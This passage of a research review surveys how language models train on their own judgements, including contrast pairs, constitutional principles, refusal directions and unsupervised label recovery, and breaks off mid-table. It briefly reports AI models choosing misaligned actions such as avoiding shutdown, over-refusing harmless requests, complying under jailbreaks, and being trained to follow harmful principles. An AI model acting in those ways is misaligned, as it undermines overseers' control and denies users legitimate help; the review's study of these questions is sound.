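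Contrast pairs fit the same framework if the self-reward is the log ratio of a response's probabilities under the positive and negative prompts. The formula for reinforcement learning then becomes the target that Stephan and colleagues derived. On this view, RLCD trains a model to find responses that it could already recognize using the two prompts.

### Does a model's favorite answer tend to be right?

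The theory shows how a model can come to prefer the responses with the highest self-reward, but not that these responses are good, so Huang and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers. They drew 50 responses per question from seven models, including Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and several from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. The questions covered mathematics, logic and college science, and an eighth model played an arithmetic game.

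Keeping the most probable of the 50 responses beat a single random draw for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding less consistently. Every model did better than greedy decoding on at least one task, and on every task at least one model did better, but in some combinations accuracy fell as the number of draws rose. Llama 3.2 3B's probabilities predicted correctness poorly. With GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics, the method favored short responses, which have high probabilities because they contain few tokens. These responses skipped the reasoning that the problems needed. Dividing the log-probability by the response length, or taking a majority vote over the final answers, generally gave larger gains.

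In nearly every case, at least one of the 50 responses was correct. For mathematics, this suggests that better self-rewards could achieve much more. The evidence is weaker for the true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, because 50 blind guesses would almost always include the right answer.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the selected responses, using four combinations of model and task that had looked promising. Compared with the base model's greedy answers, Phi-3.5 Mini's accuracy rose by 19 per cent on competition mathematics, 12 per cent on logic and 2 per cent on grade-school mathematics. Mistral 7B's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 9 per cent, plus or minus 6. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gains. The results still show that training can store the result of a search over 50 responses, and that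 the model's own probabilities are enough to guide that search on some tasks.

### Why learn a reward first?

Unlike DLMA, RLCD trains a preference model before it trains the language model. This extra step seems wasteful, because the preference model can lose information from the contrast pairs but can't add any, and neither can sampling new responses for it to score.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that training directly on preferences and training through a reward model give the same result if reward models and language models can represent the same set of preferences and training is perfect. In practice, the results differ. The experiments trained Pythia models to summarize texts from human preferences. The direct route used DPO on the human preference pairs. The indirect route trained a reward model of the same size on those pairs, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each text,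 and then used DPO on the best and worst. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained models' summaries to summaries written by people.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Direct route | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Direct route, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| Indirect route, from the same starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
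| Indirect route, starting from the directly trained model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

According to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the difference arises because judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. The reward model therefore finds a simple rule that accounts for the human choices, and further training only has to find a writer that scores well under that rule. Training directly on the pairs searches through all possible writers, including many that fit the pairs without following any simple rule.

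Further experiments support this explanation. When a 6.9B model wrote several summaries and a reward model picked the best, a 1.4B reward model did nearly as well as a 6.9B one, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. The indirect route should also lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, it won 23.2 per cent of comparisons, against 21.9 per cent for the direct route. Another experiment scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a perfect judge would need the reference text, and a writer with that text could simply copy it. The indirect route scored 0.352 in that experiment and the direct route 0.354.

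The preferences in these experiments came from human raters, GPT-4o or the overlap score, so the loop was not closed. But the comparison uses the same preference data throughout, so the gain comes from processing the data differently. For contrast pairs, searching for a simple rule could help or harm, because the simplest rule that separates the two kinds of output might be "avoid insults" or "begin with an apology".

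### What do the guarantees for self-rewarding promise?

Sharpening in its basic form uses a fixed base model as the judge. In self-rewarding training the judge changes too, since each round's model scores the responses for the next. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove guarantees for a version in which the reward is the current model's log-probability. Leaving out logarithmic factors, after T rounds with n response pairs each, the share of queries on which the final model gives its top response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

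1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the starting model's value of the coverage measure C. The number c is the lowest probability that any round's model gives to its own top response on any query, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and its runner-up. The theorem assumes that c and γ stay above zero in every round and that the model can represent the ideal result of each update.

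Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition makes up for a poor starting model, because the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The definition of c weakens this conclusion. It also covers the starting model, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the term that remains. For example, if the starting model gives its top response a probability of 0.01 on every query, √κ₀ is 10 and 1/√c is at least 10. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. The term that remains also depends on the starting model, through c.

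The theorem's definition of success matters more for alignment. The theorem concerns the probability that the final model gives to whatever response it prefers by then. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not aim at any outside preference. With perfect updates at β = 1, three rounds would raise the probability of "Canberra." from 0.36 to 0.51, then 0.76, then 0.96. If the base model had ranked "It is Sydney." first with the same probabilities, it would become confident of Sydney at the same rate, and the guarantee would still hold.

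### Measuring the gain in bits

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a way to compare prompting and training in a single unit. An answer's code length is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it. Let D be some data, Q the right answer to a new query, and Z what the model retains of D, either in its context or in its weights. The average number of bits that D saves on new answers is then

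average saving = I(Q;Z) + prior repair − decoding loss

The first term is the information that Z holds about the answer. Prior repair is the most a model can gain by correcting its general expectations about answers, such as their format and how often each one occurs. It is the KL divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's original one. Decoding loss is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible predictions from Z.

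Prior repair explains how an uninformative prompt can help. Suppose 90 per cent of the developers who write "responsible response" want an answer with a warning about cleaning products and 10 per cent want a refusal, while the base model gives warnings 60 per cent of the time. If the prompt moves the model to 90 per cent, the average saving is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits

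The prompt still carries no information about which kind of developer wrote it. It only makes the model better at serving the typical one.

The formula also implies that fine-tuning can improve on prompting with the same data by at most the prompted model's decoding loss, measured in code length, if the data fit into the context and the model retains all of them there. Any gain must then come from information that the prompted model had in its context but did not use. The same should hold for context distillation, as long as the training queries add no outside information about the right answers.

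How much a model wastes this way varies. GPT-2 predicted new passages better after fine-tuning on four passages of Shakespeare than with those four in its context, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so its decoding loss was at least that large. Chlon and Huang attribute the difference to fine-tuning repairing the model's prior, which the context failed to do. They also trained a small transformer specifically to learn from examples in its context. Its decoding loss on a block of 16 new examples was only about 0.3 to 0.4 bits, so fine-tuning could add almost nothing.

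### From mathematics to values

A model's answer about the capital of Australia can be checked against a fact that doesn't depend on the model. Huang and colleagues could discover that the self-reward was misleading for Llama 3.2 3B because they had an answer key. Suppose the five responses in the table were instead five ways of handling the question about cleaning products, with the same probabilities. Sharpening would work exactly as before, and the model would settle on the most probable response. But there is no answer key for the right policy, and the only check inside the loop is the model's own evaluation of its responses.

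The reply still applies when the principle text determines what to do in a case but the answer is hard to work out. Suppose the text requires a warning about any mixture that gives off a toxic gas, but never mentions acid, and a user wants to combine bleach with an acidic toilet cleaner. A model that knows some chemistry can work out that the mixture releases chlorine and that the principle therefore requires a warning. Training on many such conclusions could make the model warn people promptly when it would otherwise have missed the connection. This is deduction in Hintikka's sense, with the text and the chemical facts as premises.

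A model can also check its responses for consistency, though this is a weaker check. It might answer a question about mixing bleach and ammonia but refuse the same question if the user calls bleach "sodium hypochlorite solution." Under any standard that treats the two questions alike, at least one response must be wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which one to change.

Some evidence suggests that self-rewards can track people's judgements of conduct. For example, DLMA's log-ratio score usually agreed with human annotators on a model's own contrast pairs. The researchers needed human labels to check this, and the result shows agreement with those annotators rather than with any particular developer.

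More computation doesn't help when the text doesn't specify the standard. Xu and colleagues prove that if X and Y are independent, X contains no usable information about Y, whatever rules the reasoner can apply. This result applies to the example with the vague prompts because the contrast pairs there are independent of whether the developer wants warnings or refusals.

A model could make its own opinions perfectly coherent and still have to guess what its developer meant, because the developer's intention is a fact about somebody else. People do appear to learn what they value by thinking about it, but a person thinking through a hard case is usually trying to find out what they themselves would endorse, so their considered opinion is at least part of the answer.

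## Were the values already in the pretrained model?

A closed loop provides no new information about what its developer meant, so a trained model's information about good conduct must come from the principle text or from pretraining. Many principle texts are only a few words long, so most of that information must come from pretraining. Young's latent value hypothesis proposes that pretraining on human writing encodes the difference between good and bad conduct as directions inside the network, which ordinary generation hardly uses. Under this hypothesis, a prompt containing principles activates these directions, and training connects them to the model's usual output. The theory is about AI feedback, but much of the mathematics also applies to contrast pairs.

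### A linear model of values

When a model processes a query x and a response y, its activations form a long list of numbers, h. A direction v is another such list, and the inner product ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along it. Young assumes that three directions matter:

- The true-value direction v\* determines how safe a response really is: S = ⟨h, v\*⟩ + ε. The noise ε stands for aspects of safety that the activations don't capture.
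- The generation direction w determines what the base model tends to write: log π(y | x) = ⟨h, w⟩ + a constant for each query.
- The constitution's direction v_c determines how the model judges when it has the principles in its prompt: P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(⟨h₁ − h₂, v_c⟩).

Under these assumptions the reward for a response is ⟨h, v_c⟩. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then gives

log π\*(y | x) = ⟨h, w + v_c/β⟩ + constant

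Training therefore adds a multiple of the constitution's direction to the generation direction. For a small step, the change in average safety is approximately

(1/β) × ⟨Σv_c, v\*⟩

where Σ is the covariance of the activations, which records how much they vary across the base model's responses and which of them vary together. If they vary equally and independently in all directions, training helps whenever v_c points even slightly towards v\*. The paper's abstract has a stricter condition, that v_c must correlate with true values better than w does, but the theorem doesn't need it.

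Young gives an example with two dimensions, one for true values and one for everything else. The last column shows how closely each direction matches v\*, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

| Direction | True values | Everything else | Match with v\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, before training | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Good constitution | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Generation after training on it, β = 1 | 1.05 | 1.305 | 0.63 |
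| Adverse constitution | −0.80 | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| Generation after training on it, β = 1 | −0.70 | 1.595 | −0.40 |

Before training, the model has almost no preference between safe and harmful responses. Training with the good constitution makes it clearly favor safe responses, while training with the adverse one makes it favor harmful ones.

### Why should the constitution point the right way?

The explanation of the gap between what a model knows and what it does depends on two claims about these directions. If only a small fraction η of pretraining text concerns values, w should match v\* only to about the degree η. The constitution directly concerns values, so v_c should match v\* almost perfectly. With η at 1 per cent, the difference between the two matches is about 0.99.

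But Young assumes the near-perfect match, which is much of what needed explaining. This leaves open why the words "less harmful" would activate the direction of true safety and not, say, the direction of polite refusal. Young concedes that the theory cannot predict which direction a given text activates, and that the direction might reflect a proxy that merely satisfies the prompt. The paper reports no new experiments.

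In the RLCD experiments, LLaMA-7B did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, which counts against the assumption, at least for small models. In the linear model, this result would mean that the prompt activated a direction pointing slightly away from those preferences.

Contrast pairs offer a better reason to expect a good match. Suppose the positive and negative prompts change the generation direction to w₊ and w₋ but leave the activations for a given response unchanged. The ideal score from RLCD is then

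log [P(y | p₊) / P(y | p₋)] = ⟨h, w₊ − w₋⟩ + constant

so w₊ − w₋ takes the place of v_c. Whatever the two prompts have in common cancels out. For example, if w₊ is (0.40, 1.00) and w₋ is (−0.20, 0.95), their difference is (0.60, 0.05). The positive prompt's own direction has a match of only 0.37 with true values, but the difference has a match of over 0.99. This requires the prompts to differ in little besides harmfulness. In a real network the prompt also changes the activations themselves, so the cancellation is only approximate.

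### A ceiling and a way to make things worse

No matter how good the constitution is, the model can't select for aspects of safety that its activations don't encode. Young measures how well the activations encode safety by ρ, the correlation between true safety and the part of it that they encode. If the activations account for 64 per cent of the variance in safety, ρ is 0.8.

The proof considers a choice between two random responses. If safety has a standard deviation of σ_S, an all-knowing judge who always picks the safer response gets an average safety of σ_S/√π, or 0.56 σ_S, above that of a random pick. A judge who sees only the encoded part gets ρ times as much. The loss is therefore at least

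(1 − ρ) × σ_S / √π

With ρ at 0.8, the judge gets 80 per cent of the possible gain, and more preference pairs wouldn't help. Young says that standard arguments extend this from one choice to whole policies, but does not give them. A separate limit is that a value can be perfectly encoded and still be out of reach if no wording activates it.

Young also proves that some constitutions make a model worse. Pretraining text includes forums that endorse manipulation and violence, so it plausibly encodes directions that point away from v\*. Training on a text that activates one of these directions reduces safety. The proof assumes that such a text exists, so the theorem adds little to its premise. Contrast pairs don't require this assumption, because swapping the two prompts reverses w₊ − w₋ and turns an improvement into a harm. An adverse constitution doesn't have to look malicious. Young suggests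 that asking a model to be authentic, or not preachy, might be enough to reduce safety.

The theory works best for qualities of which more is always better. It works less well for caution about household chemicals, because a model can warn too little or too much. A constitution that calls for caution helps in the first case and does harm in the second, so no single direction is always better. With several values, a constitution may also improve one at the expense of another. If the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are 120 degrees apart, only a 60-degree range of directions between them improves both. Young concludes that designing a constitution involves choosing how much each value should count, which is a moral choice as well as a technical one.

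### Refusals in base models

Most of the evidence Young cites for values in pretrained models concerns refusals. In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing a single direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Young argues that alignment training strengthens this direction but does not create it.

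*Base LLMs refuse too*, a LessWrong post, tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions and counted replies that began with phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals. On average the base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful instructions and their chat versions refused 90 per cent. Both refused 3 per cent of harmless requests. The researchers then computed a refusal direction, the difference between the average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Adding this direction made the base models refuse over 88 per cent of harmful requests. Removing it practically eliminated refusals in two of them, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Directions taken from the chat versions also worked in these base models, which suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism.

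However, both models appeared after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include chatbot refusals. Readers of the post added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, had been trained partly on text written by earlier Qwen models. LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. Adding its own refusal direction often made it respond that it didn't understand or couldn't help, and removing the direction did not stop its refusals.

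In another test by one of the post's authors, Pythia 12B, a model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt just labeled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused 100 per cent when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were confused. A base model predicts how a transcript will continue, and assistants in its training text often decline requests. Refusing in this way takes some knowledge of how assistants behave, but not necessarily a general sense of right and wrong.

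A refusal direction is a poor stand-in for v\*. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 matched sets of four prompts to compare refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model couldn't answer, and found that both kinds share a direction. Earlier layers seem to determine that the model will refuse, and later layers specify whether the reason is danger or ignorance.

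Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed eleven directions from different kinds of refusal and other noncompliance, including responses to incomplete questions and to requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had a similarity to one another of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Pushing the activations along any of them had much the same effect: the model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. Such a push would make a model refuse the question about cleaning products without making it better at recognizing dangerous questions.

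The best evidence of a gap between what a model represents and what it does comes from Zhao and colleagues (2025), as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. They found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, a model could still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. Jailbreaks target models that have learned to refuse, so this is evidence about trained assistants, not base models.

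### Small changes and shared directions

If pretraining has already encoded the relevant values, safety training should need to change the model only a little. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the change in Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning to refuse jailbreaks. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it, then counted how many independent directions accounted for most of the change. One direction was enough in each of the first ten layers. The number peaked around layer 20 but was small in every layer. This small change reduced a standard score for harmful responses from 0.65 to 0.05.

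Young treats this as support for the idea that values occupy only a few directions. But Pan and colleagues started from the Instruct version of Llama, which had already been through alignment training, so their result can't show what pretraining contributed. They also trained for one narrow goal, and teaching a model a single habit might produce a simple change whether or not the model already understood the reasons for it.

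Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give another reason for doubt. They identified the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. They kept only the part of the new weight changes that lay along the alignment directions. The part kept from mathematics training improved mathematics more than an equally large random part did, and the part kept from harmful training made the model more harmful. The alignment directions are simply directions in which weight changes strongly affect behavior. In tests on both weights and activations, they found no linear subspace specific to safety.

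Work on conflicts between values fits the linear picture better. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as privacy against autonomy, and had another model judge which value each response favored. They assigned every value a position on a shared axis inside the network. Suppose harmlessness is at 0.4, honesty at 0.1 and helpfulness at −0.5. In conflicts with helpfulness, harmlessness is ahead by 0.9 and honesty by 0.6, so harmlessness should be 0.3 ahead of honesty, even if nobody has labeled a conflict between those two.

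This method's average scores for predicting the outcomes of unlabeled conflicts ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Qwen2.5-7B, pushing the activations along the predicted directions shifted the balance the intended way in all eight conflicts tested. The average shift was 42.8 points on the judge's scale, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the conflict itself and 3.2 for random ones.

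The axis mostly separates helpfulness and autonomy from protective values such as privacy and fairness. It was much less reliable among the protective values themselves, and in one test with few labeled conflicts it put honesty and fairness on the wrong side of privacy. A model might therefore clearly represent the contrast between helping and holding back, but only vaguely represent the order of its reasons for holding back. All five models had already been instruction-tuned, so Che and Wu's results don't show whether pretraining created the axis.

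### Changing the pretraining text

The direct way to find out what pretraining contributes is to change it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

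They tested the base models with 4,174 questions that each offered an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations from the articles but not those from the textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
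|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect even on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular situations. All four models then received the same fine-tuning, including about 176,000 safety examples. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on the documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on unchanged text. Adding these documents only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit.

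This is strong evidence that pretraining shapes conduct, but it supports only part of the latent value hypothesis. In Young's terms, the added documents probably changed the generation direction w, since they described what an AI does and why. The experiment doesn't show whether the model trained on unchanged text could recognize the aligned action even when it didn't choose it. A more direct test would remove moral discussion from the pretraining text, then check whether contrast pairs still improved the model. Someone also had to decide which behavior the added documents would present as good, so the standard still comes from outside the model, though it enters earlier in training than usual.

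### Recovering judgements without labels

*Unsupervised elicitation* tries to recover what a base model already knows without giving it any right answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model. Each set of labels D gets the score

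U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

The first term is high if the model can predict each label yᵢ from the others, and α sets how much this counts. The second prevents the method from, for example, calling A better than B and B better than A. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
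3. Resolve any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the new labels if the score rises, and occasionally even if it falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
5. Repeat from step 2, then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

The method might be given four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. It can mark honesty and correct code as more harmless, or it can mark lying and cheating as more harmless. Neither answer contains a contradiction, but the model assigns the first a higher probability because it has learned how people use the word "harmless".

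The next table compares Llama 3.1 base models fine-tuned on ICM's labels with the same models fine-tuned on labels from outside.

| Task | Outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | One human judgement per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |

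The last row is direct evidence that a base model contains usable information about conduct. The test labels came from majority votes among four people, so the 68 per cent figure measures agreement with an average opinion. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On another reward model, this version scored about as highly overall as one trained on production-quality human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and coding.

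But with only a prompt, even a carefully optimized one, the base models were often no more accurate than guessing. This weakens Young's account of a constitution as a key that retrieves the right values, because the models had the information but the prompt didn't bring it out. ICM had to compare many examples with each other to do that.

The method can also recover only what is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun", and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. The preference was simple enough to convey in a sentence such as "Prefer poems that mention the sun", but nothing in the model or the task description distinguished it from a preference for poems about the moon. The vague prompt "responsible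 response" has the same problem.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) generalizes this point by analyzing ICM and similar methods as searches for the answers that are jointly most probable. The pretrained model serves as the prior, which is the set of probabilities the search starts from. These methods can make a model's judgements more coherent, but the prior determines which coherent set they favor. Wen and colleagues therefore expect people to keep writing the constitutions and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

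### Whose values are they?

Young acknowledges that the values in pretraining reflect the biases of internet text, and that treating v\* as a single direction ignores real disagreements between communities. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and moral attitudes, to Claude Sonnet 4. The questions were chosen because countries disagree about them, and covered subjects such as religion, the family and political authority. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the national averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States ranked fourteenth, and Libya and Pakistan had the lowest correlations, at just under 0.3.

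On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 national averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02. This shows that Claude takes firm positions, but individual people may also hold them. A national average reaches the end of the scale only if everybody chooses that answer, so any person who answers 10 on this question is also outside the range.

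Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for personal advice and added a sentence naming the country the user was writing from. In three quarters of cases, this made no difference to the position Claude's advice implied. The average effect size across twelve countries was 0.11, and researchers conventionally call even 0.2 small. The model may still know other cultures' values, since naming the user's country isn't a request to adopt its norms. In earlier research that Pourdavood reviews, researchers told GPT models to answer as a person from a given country would, and this brought the models' answers closer to the survey for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

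These results can't separate the effect of the constitution from that of pretraining, which would require comparing the same base model with and without constitutional training. Pourdavood suggests that the two reinforce each other, because English-language text already leans towards Western values and people from the same tradition wrote the principles. An instruction to choose the "least discriminatory" response also sets no limit, which could push answers towards the end of the scale. The models tested were released before the current *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) was published in January 2026. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the first constitution consisted of short rules drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, while the current one favors broad values and explains its reasons.

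## What does the text of the principles contribute?

Pretraining leaves a base model with many different standards of conduct. A principle can refer to a standard that the model already represents or specify one that it lacks. For the question about mixing cleaning products, the phrase "responsible response" can only refer to an existing standard. Its effect depends on how the people who wrote the pretraining text used the word "responsible", and the same phrase might lead to a different policy in another base model. If a manufacturer wants the model to name the gas first and then give the company's helpline number, the pretraining text doesn't contain this rule, so the manufacturer has to write it out, including the number.

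A researcher can test whether content came from the text or the model by changing the text and training again. If the helpline number in the text is changed and the trained model gives the new number, the number came from the text. If a dozen different wordings all produce the same behavior, most of the content came from the model.

Texts that specify how to decide particular cases tend to be long. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes documents that set out how a model should classify conversations. The one on harassment runs to over 300 lines, and each rule settles a boundary case that would otherwise remain open. The document is meant to determine the answer, whatever opinions the model starts with. A principle such as "be helpful and honest" leaves nearly all of those cases to the model.

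### How much can a short text hold?

An outside signal can add no more information about the standard than it contains, so the length of a text limits what it can contribute. RLCD's harmlessness prompts use 32 short descriptions, which add up to 113 words. LLaMA's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, and choosing one of them takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits. Long words break into several tokens, and commas and parentheses also count, so three tokens per word is a generous allowance:

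113 × 3 × 15 ≈ 5,100 bits

The real content is much smaller, because English is predictable and most of the negative descriptions reverse the positive ones. For example, a reader who has seen "ethical and moral response" can guess its negative counterpart. Yang and colleagues also matched their 16 pairs to 16 instructions that Anthropic had written for Constitutional AI.

Human labels can carry more information than the text of the principles. RLCD used slightly over 40,000 conversations for harmlessness. A judgement about which of two responses is better carries at most one bit, so one comparison per conversation would carry at most about 40,000 bits in total. If the raters misapply the standard one time in five, the limit falls to 0.28 bits per comparison, or about 11,000 bits in total, which is still twice the generous estimate for the text.

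Pointing to a standard the model already represents takes very few bits. If a model represents a thousand standards well enough to follow any of them, ten bits are enough to single one out, and a two-word phrase can hold about 30. Specifying a new standard takes far more: one that settles a thousand unrelated cases, each with four equally likely answers, takes 2,000 bits. The upper limit on how many bits a text can hold measures only its capacity, so a list of fish species could hold as many bits as RLCD's descriptions and have no bearing on conduct.

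### Changing the principles

If short texts mainly point, rewording them should make little difference as long as they point to the same standard. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, provided some early evidence. They began with a model that human feedback had already trained to be helpful, and their method had two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. A pretrained model is then fine-tuned on the rewritten answers.
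2. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback follows, with the principles guiding the judging model.

At each step, the program draws one of 16 principles at random. When Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in the first stage, the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers did not change significantly. Many of the 16 principles resemble each other, so a longer list added little content, which weakens the test. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to make the answers more varied, which would help the later reinforcement learning.

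The model's written criticisms also mattered surprisingly little. Many were inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did about as well when they skipped the criticism and rewrote the answer directly. A general instruction to remove harmful content was evidently enough for the model to improve its answer without reasoning carefully from the principle.

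Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how general the principles can be. They wrote four principles for each of five traits that an AI system might express, such as a desire for power or self-preservation, and nine general principles that all expressed one idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". In the cleanest comparison, they changed only the principles and kept the questions, answer pairs and judging model the same. They then trained a preference model on each set of verdicts.

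At 175 billion weights, the preference model trained with the general list nearly matched the one trained with the specific principles on some traits. But on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, it preferred the harmless answer in only about 60 per cent of cases. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. A general principle can point the model to a standard only to the extent that the model can infer what the principle implies.

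The general list seemed to work only with a preference model of 175 billion weights, while one with 52 billion could already learn some of the simpler traits from the specific principles. In every case, a model with 175 billion weights read the principles and gave the verdicts. The experiment varied only the size of the preference model that learned from those verdicts, so it doesn't show how well a smaller model would have interpreted "best for humanity".

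Kundu and colleagues consider it a drawback that such a short text leaves important normative questions to an opaque model. They found that more detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

### Training a model to tell principles apart

A developer can train a model to follow whichever principles are in its prompt, instead of training one standard into the weights. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information: Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called SAMI. A language model writes principles and their opposites, and a program combines these into different constitutions. For each query, the program draws two constitutions, and the base model writes a response under each.

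Training then increases the conditional mutual information I(Y;C | X), which measures how much a response Y reveals about the constitution C behind it, given the query X. The exact value is intractable, so SAMI maximizes a lower bound. For a query x, constitutions c₁ to c_N and the responses y₁ to y_N written under them, the objective is

average over j of ½ × [log (π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / meanₖ π(yₖ | x, cⱼ)) + log (π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / meanₖ π(yⱼ | x, cₖ))]

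The first logarithm is large if the constitution makes its paired response more probable than the other responses. The second is large if the response is more probable under its paired constitution than under the others. The table gives invented probabilities for two constitutions.

| Constitution in the prompt | Response A, written under "be harmless" | Response B, written under "be harmful" |
|---|---|---|
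| "Be harmless" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Be harmful" | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For response A, the two ratios are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.6/0.45 = 1.33. For response B, they are 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and 0.5/0.35 = 1.43. The base-2 logarithms of these four ratios average 0.46 bits. The maximum is one bit, which the model would reach if each response were possible only under its own constitution.

SAMI is closely related to RLCD. With two constitutions, the second ratio equals 2σ(R), where R is the log ratio of the response's probabilities under the two constitutions, as in RLCD's ideal score. But SAMI treats neither constitution as the good one. Swapping "harmless" and "harmful" along with their responses leaves the objective unchanged, so the model learns to follow both, and whoever writes the prompt after training chooses which one it follows. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also train models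 to follow harmful principles.

The experiments therefore gave the trained and untrained models the same constitution in their prompts, and GPT-4 judged which response fitted it better. For dialogue, Claude Opus wrote the principles, and Mistral 7B was the base model. After three rounds, the trained model had length-corrected win rates of 66 per cent on helpfulness queries and 77 per cent on harmlessness queries. It also narrowly beat Mistral 7B Instruct, a version with ordinary instruction training, with win rates of about 55 and 57 per cent.

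Each round restarted from the base model, so the final model was only six gradient steps from it, trained on 768 examples. That gave it little opportunity to learn a new standard. In one example, the base model explained how to pick a lock, while the trained model declined and recommended a locksmith. The word "harmless" doesn't specify whether a model should explain lock picking, so that policy must have come largely from the model.

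Fränken and colleagues tested whether a strong model has to write the principles. They had either Mistral 7B Instruct or Claude Opus write principles for concise and comprehensive summaries. The table shows the trained models' win rates.

| Model in training | Author of the principles | Against its own base model | Against Mistral 7B Instruct |
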